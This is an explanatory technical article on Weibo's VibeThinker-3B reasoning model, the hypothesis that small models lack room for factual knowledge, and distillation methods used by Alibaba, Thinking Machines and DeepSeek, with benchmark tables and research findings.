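In June 2026, seven months after VibeThinker-1.5B, Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, which has twice as many parameters. It matches some models more than 200 times its size in competition mathematics, but it is far behind them on graduate-level science questions. Its developers, Xu and colleagues, think this is because a small model has room for reasoning but not for broad factual knowledge.

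### How Weibo trained the 3B model

Weibo fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model in Alibaba's programming series, on reasoning traces from unnamed stronger models. It made five passes over the whole dataset, then two more over the hardest part, which contained only traces of at least 5,000 tokens for problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

Reinforcement learning followed, first in mathematics, then in code and then in science. Weibo kept the weighting formula it had used for the 1.5B model, but allowed answers of up to 64,000 tokens from the start instead of beginning with a low limit as before. It made this change because cutting off long answers early in training damaged the new model's ability to reason at length, and raising the limit later did not fully restore it.

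A model that trains on one subject after another can lose some of what it learned earlier. To prevent this, Weibo saved a checkpoint after each of the three subjects, collected correct traces from all the checkpoints, and fine-tuned a single model on the mixture. The teachers were therefore versions of the student. Weibo favoured correct traces to which the student still assigned a fairly low probability, because the student had more to learn from them. A final round of reinforcement learning taught the model to follow instructions, such as those about format.

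In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka points out that Weibo published neither the total computing time nor experiments that isolate each stage. It is therefore unclear which stages mattered most, or whether the model was nearly as cheap to train as its predecessor, which cost $7,800.

### Scores beside much larger models

The table gives the scores that Xu and colleagues list for VibeThinker-3B and five other models. GLM-5 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai and Gemini 3 Pro from Google.

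| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 89.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 90.2 | 76.7 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 90.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 97.9 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | 91.7 | 97.5 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

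VibeThinker leads Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026 by less than one problem out of 30. Gemini leads by 7 to 8 points on HMMT and LiveCodeBench, which separate the large models better. Weibo again took its rivals' scores from other sources, so small differences mean little.

Weibo also tested VibeThinker on contests that LeetCode, a programming practice site, held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Of the model's 128 first submissions, 123 passed all the hidden tests. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, passed 128, GPT-5.2 passed 122 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111. The problems were only weeks old when Weibo published its results, so memorisation is unlikely to explain VibeThinker's score.

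But the test had only 32 problems, with four attempts at each. Four of VibeThinker's five failures came in a single contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16 submissions. All eight models probably failed the same hard problem every time. One more problem that hard would have added four more failures to VibeThinker's total.

VibeThinker-3B did not advance the absolute capability frontier, since GLM-5 beat it on all four tests in the table. It probably advanced the frontier of capability at a given cost on contest problems, although Weibo did not publish a cost per problem.

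### The compression-coverage hypothesis

On GPQA Diamond, VibeThinker-3B was 21.7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier 1.5B model had shown a similar weakness, scoring 46.7 to R1's 71.5. In their report on that model, Xu and colleagues acknowledged a considerable gap in general knowledge but expected better methods to close it. By June 2026, they thought the gap depended on model size.

Their explanation, the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, divides abilities by how they use a model's parameters. Solving a problem with a checkable answer involves searching for an approach, respecting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. These operations work on many problems, so training can compress them into a small "reasoning core". But a model needs separate room for each fact, because knowing when one bridge opened does not help it work out when another did.

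If the hypothesis is right, better post-training should keep bringing small models closer to large ones in mathematics and code. Factual recall should depend mainly on size, so a new small model should recall only slightly more facts than an older one of the same size. A small model should also do well on any reasoning problem that supplies the necessary facts. Models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT got worse at factual questions as their style became more like ChatGPT's, which is at least consistent with the hypothesis.

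### Why GPQA is an imperfect test

A GPQA question usually requires both knowledge of scientific facts and several steps of reasoning, so a low score could reflect weak recall, weak reasoning or both. Each question also offers four answers, so a model that cannot recall a fact may still rule out the wrong ones.

Reasoning clearly accounts for much of the GPQA Diamond score. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b scores 56.8 at its low reasoning setting and 71.5 at its high one, with the same parameters and whatever facts they store. Model size alone does not determine the score. Qwen3.5-4B is much worse than VibeThinker at contest problems but scores 6 points higher on GPQA, where it also beats the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air by about a point.

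VibeThinker-1.5B scored 24.8 points below R1 on GPQA, while VibeThinker-3B scored only 1.3 points below it. It seems unlikely that the extra 1.5 billion parameters stored enough scientific knowledge to add 23.5 points. The different base model and the new science stage of reinforcement learning, which included multiple-choice questions, may have contributed more.

Another of Weibo's experiments gives the hypothesis some support. The researchers had VibeThinker-3B write 32 solutions to each problem, pick out five important claims in each solution, and judge whether each claim was true. They then chose the answer supported by the most reliable solutions. This removed 57% of the errors on HMMT but only 9% on GPQA. We would expect this if many GPQA errors came from missing facts, because a model can't check a claim against knowledge it lacks. However, the procedure removed only 18% of errors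 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, so extra attempts may also do little when the reasoning is too hard.

### How many facts fit into 3 billion parameters

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the storage of facts directly by training models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The researchers drew these values at random, so a model could not guess them from general knowledge and had to store them.

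Information theory gives the space each biography needs. Picking one of $n$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 n$ bits. There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, and the employer determined the place of work. Leaving aside the name, one person therefore takes

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

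which is also the figure in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), a later study that used the same kind of data.

Across many sizes and designs, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits, but it measures how much of its training data a model memorises, not how many facts the model can use to answer questions.

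The next table applies these rates to a model with 3 billion parameters. Its last column uses Allen-Zhu and Li's rough estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain at most 14 billion bits of knowledge.

| Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Biographies | Share of 14 billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 billion bits | 63 million | 21% |
| 2 | 6 billion bits | 126 million | 43% |
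| 3.6 | 10.8 billion bits | 227 million | 77% |

At 2 bits per parameter, VibeThinker-3B could hold 750 megabytes of facts, but only if it used no parameters for grammar or reasoning. GLM-5 could hold about 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much. The GLM-5 estimate allows for the somewhat lower capacity per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in models that, like GLM-5, use only some of their parameters for each token.

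Small models fail on questions about far fewer than 126 million things, so space is evidently not the only limit. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models' capacity for those facts fell 20-fold. A 3B model with the same loss would have room for about 3 million biographies. When the researchers marked the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, the loss was only 2-fold. Better pretraining data might therefore give a small model much more knowledge without making it larger.

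Distillation on reasoning traces is a poor way to add this knowledge. Weibo made at most seven passes over its fine-tuning data, so most facts in it would have appeared far fewer than 100 times during training. Some may also have been false, since Weibo selected traces mainly by whether they reached the right answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined traces in which two small Qwen3 models had answered trivia questions correctly. It classed 42% of the 4B model's sentences and 32% of the 8B model's as hallucinated, and found that further training could entrench such errors. On 39 questions where the researchers could compare an error with the true fact, a model chose the true fact 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass.

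### Small models on tests of recall

OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss models to reason in the same way, so comparing them helps separate recall from reasoning. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that are hard to answer from memory.

| Test, without tools | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| SimpleQA | 6.7 | 16.8 |

The models score nearly the same in mathematics, but the larger one answers two and a half times as many factual questions correctly. The gap on GPQA falls in between, as expected, because GPQA tests both reasoning and factual knowledge. Size may not explain the whole gap in recall. The smaller model took just over a tenth of the chip-hours to train but uses only about 30% fewer parameters per token, so it was probably also trained on less text.

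Longer reasoning helps recall a little. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on, using trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its figures imply that reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy from 39.8% to 46.1% and the 8B model's from 52.2% to 56.4%. The 8B model answered more questions correctly without reasoning than the 4B model did with it. Reasoning also led the 4B model to abandon a correct answer on 5.8% of the questions.

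The broadest evidence comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026), which tested 201 models on up to 1,400 factual questions, from well-known capitals to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Among the 93 models of known size used to fit the trend, scores rose by about 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. On that trend, a 744-billion-parameter model would score 38 points higher than a 3-billion-parameter one.

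Li also tested whether newer models of the same size know more. By one well-known estimate, the ability that developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles every 3.5 months. If this applied to facts, scores on his test would rise by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size. They rose by 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 2 points a month. The compression-coverage hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is also a good reason not to use GPQA as a measure of knowledge.

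Li's selection of questions weakens the result somewhat. He sorted them by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selection creates some of the link with size. Li also found a strong link with size and almost no improvement over time on SimpleQA, whose questions were not selected this way, but he had data from only ten models.

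Factual recall also depends on how often a subject appears in training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found that model size and topic prominence together explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models. The advantage of larger models was mostly on obscure topics, so a small model may seem well informed until someone asks about one.

### Looking up the missing facts

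A model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to search the web and run Python code, then tested them with and without these tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. Tools raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 10.9 to 17.3, higher than the 14.9 that gpt-oss-120b reached without them. When both models had tools, the larger one led by only 1.7 points. Part of the smaller model's gain may have come from running code rather than looking up facts. On GPQA Diamond, tools added just 2.7 points to the smaller model's score, which left it well below the larger one.

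Small models can also write fairly accurately when they can browse the web. OpenAI used three tests to measure hallucinations in long factual answers from five of its reasoning models, including the small "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-5. With browsing on, every model's average hallucination rate was below 6% on each test.

Search works best when the question contains the right search terms. A model asked when a museum opened can search for the museum's name. Search is harder when the model must first work out which idea is relevant. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter imagined a question about spin in table tennis and a model with a calculator for the Magnus effect, the force that makes a spinning ball curve. A model that had never learned of the effect would have no reason to use the calculator. Another commenter replied that the model could read the Wikipedia article on table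 tennis and work from there. That might well succeed, but it takes more steps, and the model still has to judge which information is relevant.

Small models seem to have this difficulty often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models about people, places and other entities, and checked whether each answer showed that the model recognised the subject at all. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed this check 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models.

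A model must also detect when it lacks a fact, or it will answer without searching. This skill appears to depend less on size than factual recall does. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger models answered more factual questions correctly but were not consistently less prone to hallucination. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano scored higher on the paper's overall reliability index than some larger models. Training a small model to detect gaps in its knowledge may be more practical than training it to store more facts.

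VibeThinker-3B can't yet benefit from any of this, because Weibo did not train it to use tools.

### Puzzles, practical programming and agents

If VibeThinker has a general reasoning core, it should do well on problems that need no outside knowledge, even when they don't resemble contest questions. The evidence is thin and not very encouraging. In a discussion on WeiboAI's Hugging Face page, a user gave the model 80 small logic-grid puzzles, which can be solved from their clues alone. It answered 54 correctly in the required format on the first try. Its accuracy rose to 85% at best after repeated requests to fix the format, about the same as that of a compressed copy of Qwen3.5-4B, which scores 10 points lower on AIME 2026.

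Another user found VibeThinker much worse than Qwen3.5-4B at writing linear algebra code from research papers. WeiboAI, the developers' account, called the criticism fair and said the team had concentrated on contest-style programming. Both users tested the model informally, and the second used a compressed copy. Still, their results suggest that some of what VibeThinker learned is specific to contests.

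VibeThinker-3B's training is further removed from long agentic tasks, in which a model works towards a goal by taking many actions, such as running commands and editing files, and responding to the results. In the model card, Xu and colleagues advise against using it for autonomous coding because its training data included no such work. The developers said in a Hugging Face discussion that they had not evaluated it as an agent. A user who then fine-tuned it on examples of tool use reported that it became prone to overthinking.

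The gpt-oss models again allow a closer comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the smaller model scored 60.7 and the larger 62.4. The smaller model trailed by much more on Tau-Bench, where a model handles customer requests by calling a company's software. It scored 54.8 against 67.8 on tasks for a shop and 38.0 against 49.2 on tasks for an airline. So although the two models had near-equal scores in mathematics, the smaller one nearly matched the larger on only one of these two agentic tests.

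Even very large models can be excellent at mathematics but mediocre as agents. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines, scored 97.1 on AIME 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus scored 95.3. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, *TideSand* (2026) lists them at 55.1 and 53.2, compared with 89.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. VibeThinker's 94.3 on AIME 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do such work, even with tools.

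Distillation can teach agentic skills more directly, as it did for the web agents that learned from a teacher's examples of operating websites. Those agents practised the kind of task they later had to perform, whereas VibeThinker learned from problems that end with a single answer.

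## Qwen3 and distillation on the student's own attempts

Most of the students described so far learned by predicting text that another model had written. For the smaller models in its Qwen3 series, released in 2025, Alibaba added a second stage, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation led to higher mathematics scores than reinforcement learning and took about a tenth of the chip-hours.

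### What copying leaves out

A student that trains only on its teacher's traces gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so one mistake makes another more likely. Some traces show the teacher correcting itself, but a weaker student makes different mistakes.

*KDRL* (2025) points out that the problem is especially severe for reasoning models because their answers are so long. Suppose that, on average, one in every 1,000 tokens a student writes is one its teacher would never write. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and only about 1 answer in 450 of that length would contain no such tokens.

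Thinking Machines' October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on traces is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves, but in positions a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing while a coach grades every move.

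### How the teacher scores an attempt

The student first writes an answer to a problem. The teacher then processes that answer and calculates how probable it would have found each token, given everything before it. The teacher writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass through the text. Each token's score is

$$A_j = \log q(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $y_j$ is the token the student wrote at position $j$ of its answer to problem $x$, $q$ is the teacher's probability, and $p_\theta$ is the student's. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative scores. The updated student then writes new attempts.

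Suppose the problem is 2 + 3 × 4, and the student begins "First add 2", which leads to the wrong answer, 20. In this invented example, the two models give these probabilities:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| add | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on "add", where the solution went wrong. The "2" gets a slightly positive score because it follows naturally from "First add". Thinking Machines gives a real example where a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

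The loss is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At one position it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_\theta(k)\log\frac{p_\theta(k)}{q(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that after "First" the student gives 60% to "add", 30% to "multiply" and 10% to "do", while the teacher gives them 3%, 90% and 7%. The sum is 1.80 − 0.33 + 0.04, or about 1.5, and it would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. This is also the average penalty the student would get if it wrote that token many times, so developers usually skip the sum and score only the token it wrote.

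The divergence is called "reverse" because it weights the sum by the student's probabilities, so it mainly penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not. Fine-tuning on traces minimises the forward version, which weights the sum by the teacher's probabilities and so penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write.

A correct-or-incorrect reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. On-policy distillation scores every token, so a 6,100-token attempt gets 6,100 scores. It needs no answer checker and can use unfinished attempts. Unlike reinforcement learning, it can still teach the student something when every attempt at a problem fails. But the scores measure agreement with the teacher, not whether the answer is right, and the developer needs access to the teacher's token probabilities.

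### Two papers from June 2023

Robotics researchers already corrected learners that drift away from their examples by letting the learner act and having an expert label what it should have done. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied this method to Google's T5 models, with students of 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. Compared with standard distillation, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The researchers used the forward KL on two of these three tasks, so the benefit of training on the student's own text does not depend on the reverse KL.

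In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for the reverse KL on the grounds that a small model cannot cover everything a large one might write, and that trying to do so leads it to produce text the teacher almost never would. When GPT-4 marked the answers on one test set, their 7-billion-parameter student scored 76.4, compared with 73.6 for a student trained on the teacher's text and 79.0 for the teacher. They also found two problems that later researchers met again. The teacher sometimes gave high scores to repeated phrases, and the loss favoured short answers so strongly that students began to give empty ones.

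### The Qwen3 comparison

Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning. The smaller ones, with up to 30 billion parameters, learned from the larger ones instead. They trained first on the larger models' answers and then through on-policy distillation, with either the 32-billion- or the 235-billion-parameter model as the teacher.

To measure the benefit of the second stage, the Qwen team took an 8B model that had finished the first and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and coding problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives these results, with pass@64 in brackets:

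| Training | Chip-hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | – | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.6 | 42.0 |
| First stage, then reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 61.3 | 52.9 |
| First stage, then on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 63.3 | 60.3 |

At $2 per chip-hour, distillation would have cost $3,600 and reinforcement learning about $35,800. Distillation scored higher on every test, by 10 points on AIME 2025 but only 2 on GPQA Diamond. The comparison is fairer than DeepSeek's because both versions started from the same distilled model. But the result depends on how good Alibaba's reinforcement learning recipe was for a model of this size, and Mistral's results show that the recipe can matter a lot.

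The Qwen team also claims that distillation needs a tenth of the chip-hours of the full four-stage process. The table supports a narrower claim, since it covers only reinforcement learning on two subjects. The 1,800 hours also cannot include training the teacher, which itself needed reinforcement learning that raised the 235B model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1.

The 8B student that Alibaba eventually released scored 76.0 on AIME 2024, below both possible teachers. The finished 32B model scored 81.4 and the 235B model scored 85.7.

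The Qwen team took the higher pass@64 as a sign that distillation had expanded what the student could solve, but the increase amounts to one extra problem on each contest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tested a 1.7B Qwen3 student with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The distilled versions did much better than the base model when given few attempts, but the base model caught up when given many. They concluded that the method helps a student find good solutions sooner without expanding what it can solve. However, unlike the Qwen team's student, theirs had not first trained on a teacher's traces.

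### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce Alibaba's result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts dataset, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering 77,000 prompts, then raised its score to 70%.

The team used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, explaining in a note that it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, the teacher named in the post. Alibaba built Qwen3-8B from the same base model as the student and trained it by distillation from larger models. The experiment therefore shows that distillation can transfer post-training from one 8B model to another, which is probably easier than transferring the abilities of a much larger model.

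Thinking Machines compared the cost with that of more fine-tuning on traces. From the trend in its results, it estimated that the model would need about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70%, though it did not run this. The saving from distillation depends on what one counts. The table gives compute in units of 10²⁰ operations:

| Compute counted | More fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Saving |
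|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 15 | 0.82 | 18× |
| Student, plus the teacher's scoring | 15 | 1.66 | 9× |
| Student, plus the teacher's scoring and writing | 49 | 1.66 | 30× |
| All of the above, plus the first 400,000 prompts | 61 | 14 | 4.4× |

The saving is 9-fold when someone else has already published the traces and 30-fold when the developer has to generate them. Thinking Machines estimates an 18-fold saving in chip-hours, because scoring runs efficiently on many chips at once. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) supports this. Most of its training time went on generating the student's attempts, and scoring each attempt with three models instead of one added only 20% to the total.

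The last row is calculated from Thinking Machines' figures, but the company does not report it. The other three rows cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Starting from the base model would also require training on the first 400,000 prompts, which both methods need, so the total compute saving would be about 4-fold. None of the rows includes the compute used to train the teacher.

On-policy distillation still reaches the same score with less compute, however one counts the teacher's work. Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher favours neither kind of distillation, since both need one, but it does favour distillation in a comparison with reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai have since reduced the compute further by calculating the teacher's probabilities in advance. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 chip-hours.

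In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and that a student can skip the search once a teacher has found one. Producing a single model this way still takes more compute than reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher has to be trained first, so distillation saves compute only when the same teacher trains further students.

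The student seems to have learned something very general. When the team repeated the experiment with just one problem, a calculus limit that the student attempted 5,120 times, the student still came close to the teacher's score on AIME.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. This raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. The student scored far higher than its teacher on questions about the documents, but that advantage came from training on the documents themselves.

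### When a good teacher does not help

In 2026 several groups found that on-policy distillation can fail completely, even with a strong teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers with the same student, DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher when taught by JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. The student did not improve at all when taught by DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

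Li and colleagues then used JustRL-1.5B as the student. Distillation from the 7B model, which scored slightly higher than the student, lowered the student's scores to roughly their level before reinforcement learning. Distillation from the student's own earlier version had almost the same effect. They concluded that the teacher and student need similar ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have learned something the student has not. DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models had trained on the same data, so the larger one had little new to teach the smaller one, despite scoring higher.

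Wang and colleagues compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the strongest teacher gave the worst results. The student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 when it learned from this teacher, a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning. A 1.7B teacher with the same kind of training gave the best results. The 4B teacher tended to score the student's wrong answers higher than its correct ones. This scoring problem can't explain every failure, because the 7B teacher in Li and colleagues' experiment did favour correct answers.

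Part of the explanation is that a student gets scores only for tokens it writes. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, show that when a student writes a token with probability $p$ and score $A$, the resulting change in $p$ is roughly proportional to

$$|A|\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

In the arithmetic example, the student can learn to multiply first because it already does so 30% of the time. If it gave "multiply" a probability of 0.1%, it would write the word once in 1,000 attempts, and the same score would then change the probability about a hundredth as much.

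Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text first helps with this, because it makes the student more likely to produce the tokens the teacher prefers. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7B student on 200,000 of its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation, it did better throughout training than a student that skipped this step. Alibaba and Thinking Machines had also fine-tuned first. Zhang and colleagues instead switch to the forward KL at positions where the student gives the teacher's preferred tokens little probability. This raised average math accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

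Later evidence contradicts Thinking Machines' claim that the reverse KL is "unhackable", meaning that a student can do well on it only through behavior that is desirable by the teacher's standards. Once a student starts repeating itself, the teacher also assigns a high probability to further repetition, so a useless answer gets excellent scores. Zhang and colleagues and *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describe this failure, which resembles one that Gu and colleagues saw in 2023. Wang and colleagues found that averaging the scores over an answer can also reward padding, which dilutes the penalty for bad reasoning, or stopping after a few safe opening words. Limiting extreme scores prevented both.

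Long answers are also difficult because the teacher has to judge text that is less and less like its own. Li and colleagues cut off a student's long attempts at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. The researchers therefore doubt the method will extend easily to longer reasoning or to agentic tasks.

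## Older models as teachers of the next frontier model

Most of the distillation described so far ran from a stronger model to a cheaper one. Developers also use a finished model to write training data for its successor, which may be at least as large as the teacher. If the successor beats every earlier model, distillation has helped advance the absolute frontier. In the best-documented example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 model families each contributed training data to the other.

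### The order of events at DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3, its general chat model, in December 2024, a month before R1. Its descriptions of the two models give this sequence:

1. DeepSeek developed an internal reasoning model in the R1 series and collected traces from it.
2. It pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens.
3. It post-trained a copy of V3-Base partly on the internal model's reasoning. This became V3.
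4. It trained another copy of V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. This became R1-Zero.
5. It had V3 rewrite correct R1-Zero traces into readable examples, and used these to start training R1, again from V3-Base.

DeepSeek did not date these steps or name the base model behind the internal reasoning model, so some of the work may have overlapped.

The loop between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is loose. V3 gained reasoning ability from the R1 series' traces, but R1 did not start from that version of V3. Both models started from V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company added no synthetic text to V3-Base's pretraining data, although some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also used V3 to clean up traces for R1, supply general examples and judge some of the answers, which mostly made R1 more readable and more useful in general.

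DeepSeek found the internal model's traces accurate but too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking, so it trained expert models to generate V3's examples instead of copying the traces directly. It first trained these experts, in subjects such as mathematics and code, on both ordinary and R1-style answers. It then used reinforcement learning to teach them to combine the two styles, and kept their best answers as training data for V3.

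To measure what the traces were worth, DeepSeek also tried them on V2.5, the model before V3:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | Average length (tokens) | MATH-500 | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 31.1 | 718 | 74.6 | 769 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 with R1 distillation | 37.4 | 783 | 83.2 | 1,510 |

In programming, V2.5 gained 6.3 points while writing only 9% more text. In mathematics it gained 8.6 points, but its answers nearly doubled in length, so some of the improvement required more computation per answer. DeepSeek chose its settings for V3 to balance accuracy against length. A year later it was still giving up some accuracy for shorter answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that the model scored higher without a training reward that limited answer length.

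Post-training took only about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. That total leaves out earlier research, which presumably includes the work of developing the internal reasoning model.

### Two rounds of teaching inside R1

R1's own development is a better test of what happens when one generation teaches the next. After fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand edited R1-Zero traces, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning again, then repeated the process with the new model as the teacher. DeepSeek published scores for each stage:

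| Model | Latest training step | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 30.3 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on edited R1-Zero traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 17.8 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 28.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on Dev2's traces and general data | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 24.9 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 30.1 |

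The first student, Dev1, scored 19 points lower on AIME than its teacher, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning made up most of the difference, and the second student did better than its teacher. After both rounds, R1's Codeforces rating was nearly 600 points above R1-Zero's, but its AIME score was less than 2 points higher and its GPQA score was 4 points lower. Judging by SimpleQA, R1 could recall no more facts than R1-Zero.

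DeepSeek designed these stages mainly to make the model helpful and its output readable, and it rewarded traces for staying in one language even though this slightly reduced accuracy. The mathematics scores therefore probably understate what repeated teaching could achieve, but they also provide little evidence that each round automatically produces a large gain.

By December 2025, DeepSeek's V3 line was close to the overall frontier. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 90.2 on the November 2025 HMMT contest, compared with 89.2 for GPT-5 and 93.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Too much else had changed since V3 to tell how much of the improvement came from models teaching one another.

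### Searching for answers to train on

In January 2025, the writer Gwern Branwen gave an influential account of why developers might want to repeat this process. Branwen's central claim was that much of the point of a model like OpenAI's o1 was "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Branwen's argument starts from the fact that a reasoning model can solve harder problems when it uses more computation, by writing longer traces or making more attempts. This is a form of search, and it takes too much computation to use for every question, but a developer needs to find each solution only once. If a long attempt reaches the right answer, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. That model then solves similar problems quickly, so the developer can use the same amount of search on harder ones. Branwen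 thought that search alone soon stops helping, and that a better model is needed to guide it.

This resembles expert iteration, which researchers applied to the board game Hex in 2017. A neural network suggests promising moves, a slow search uses those suggestions to find better ones, and the network trains to predict the search's choices. The improved network then guides the next search. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go with the same cycle. During training it ran about 800 simulations before each move, and its network learned to predict the moves the search favoured and the winner of the game. The trained network also played well with much less search, which is why Branwen expected this kind of training to produce models that were stronger and cheap to run.

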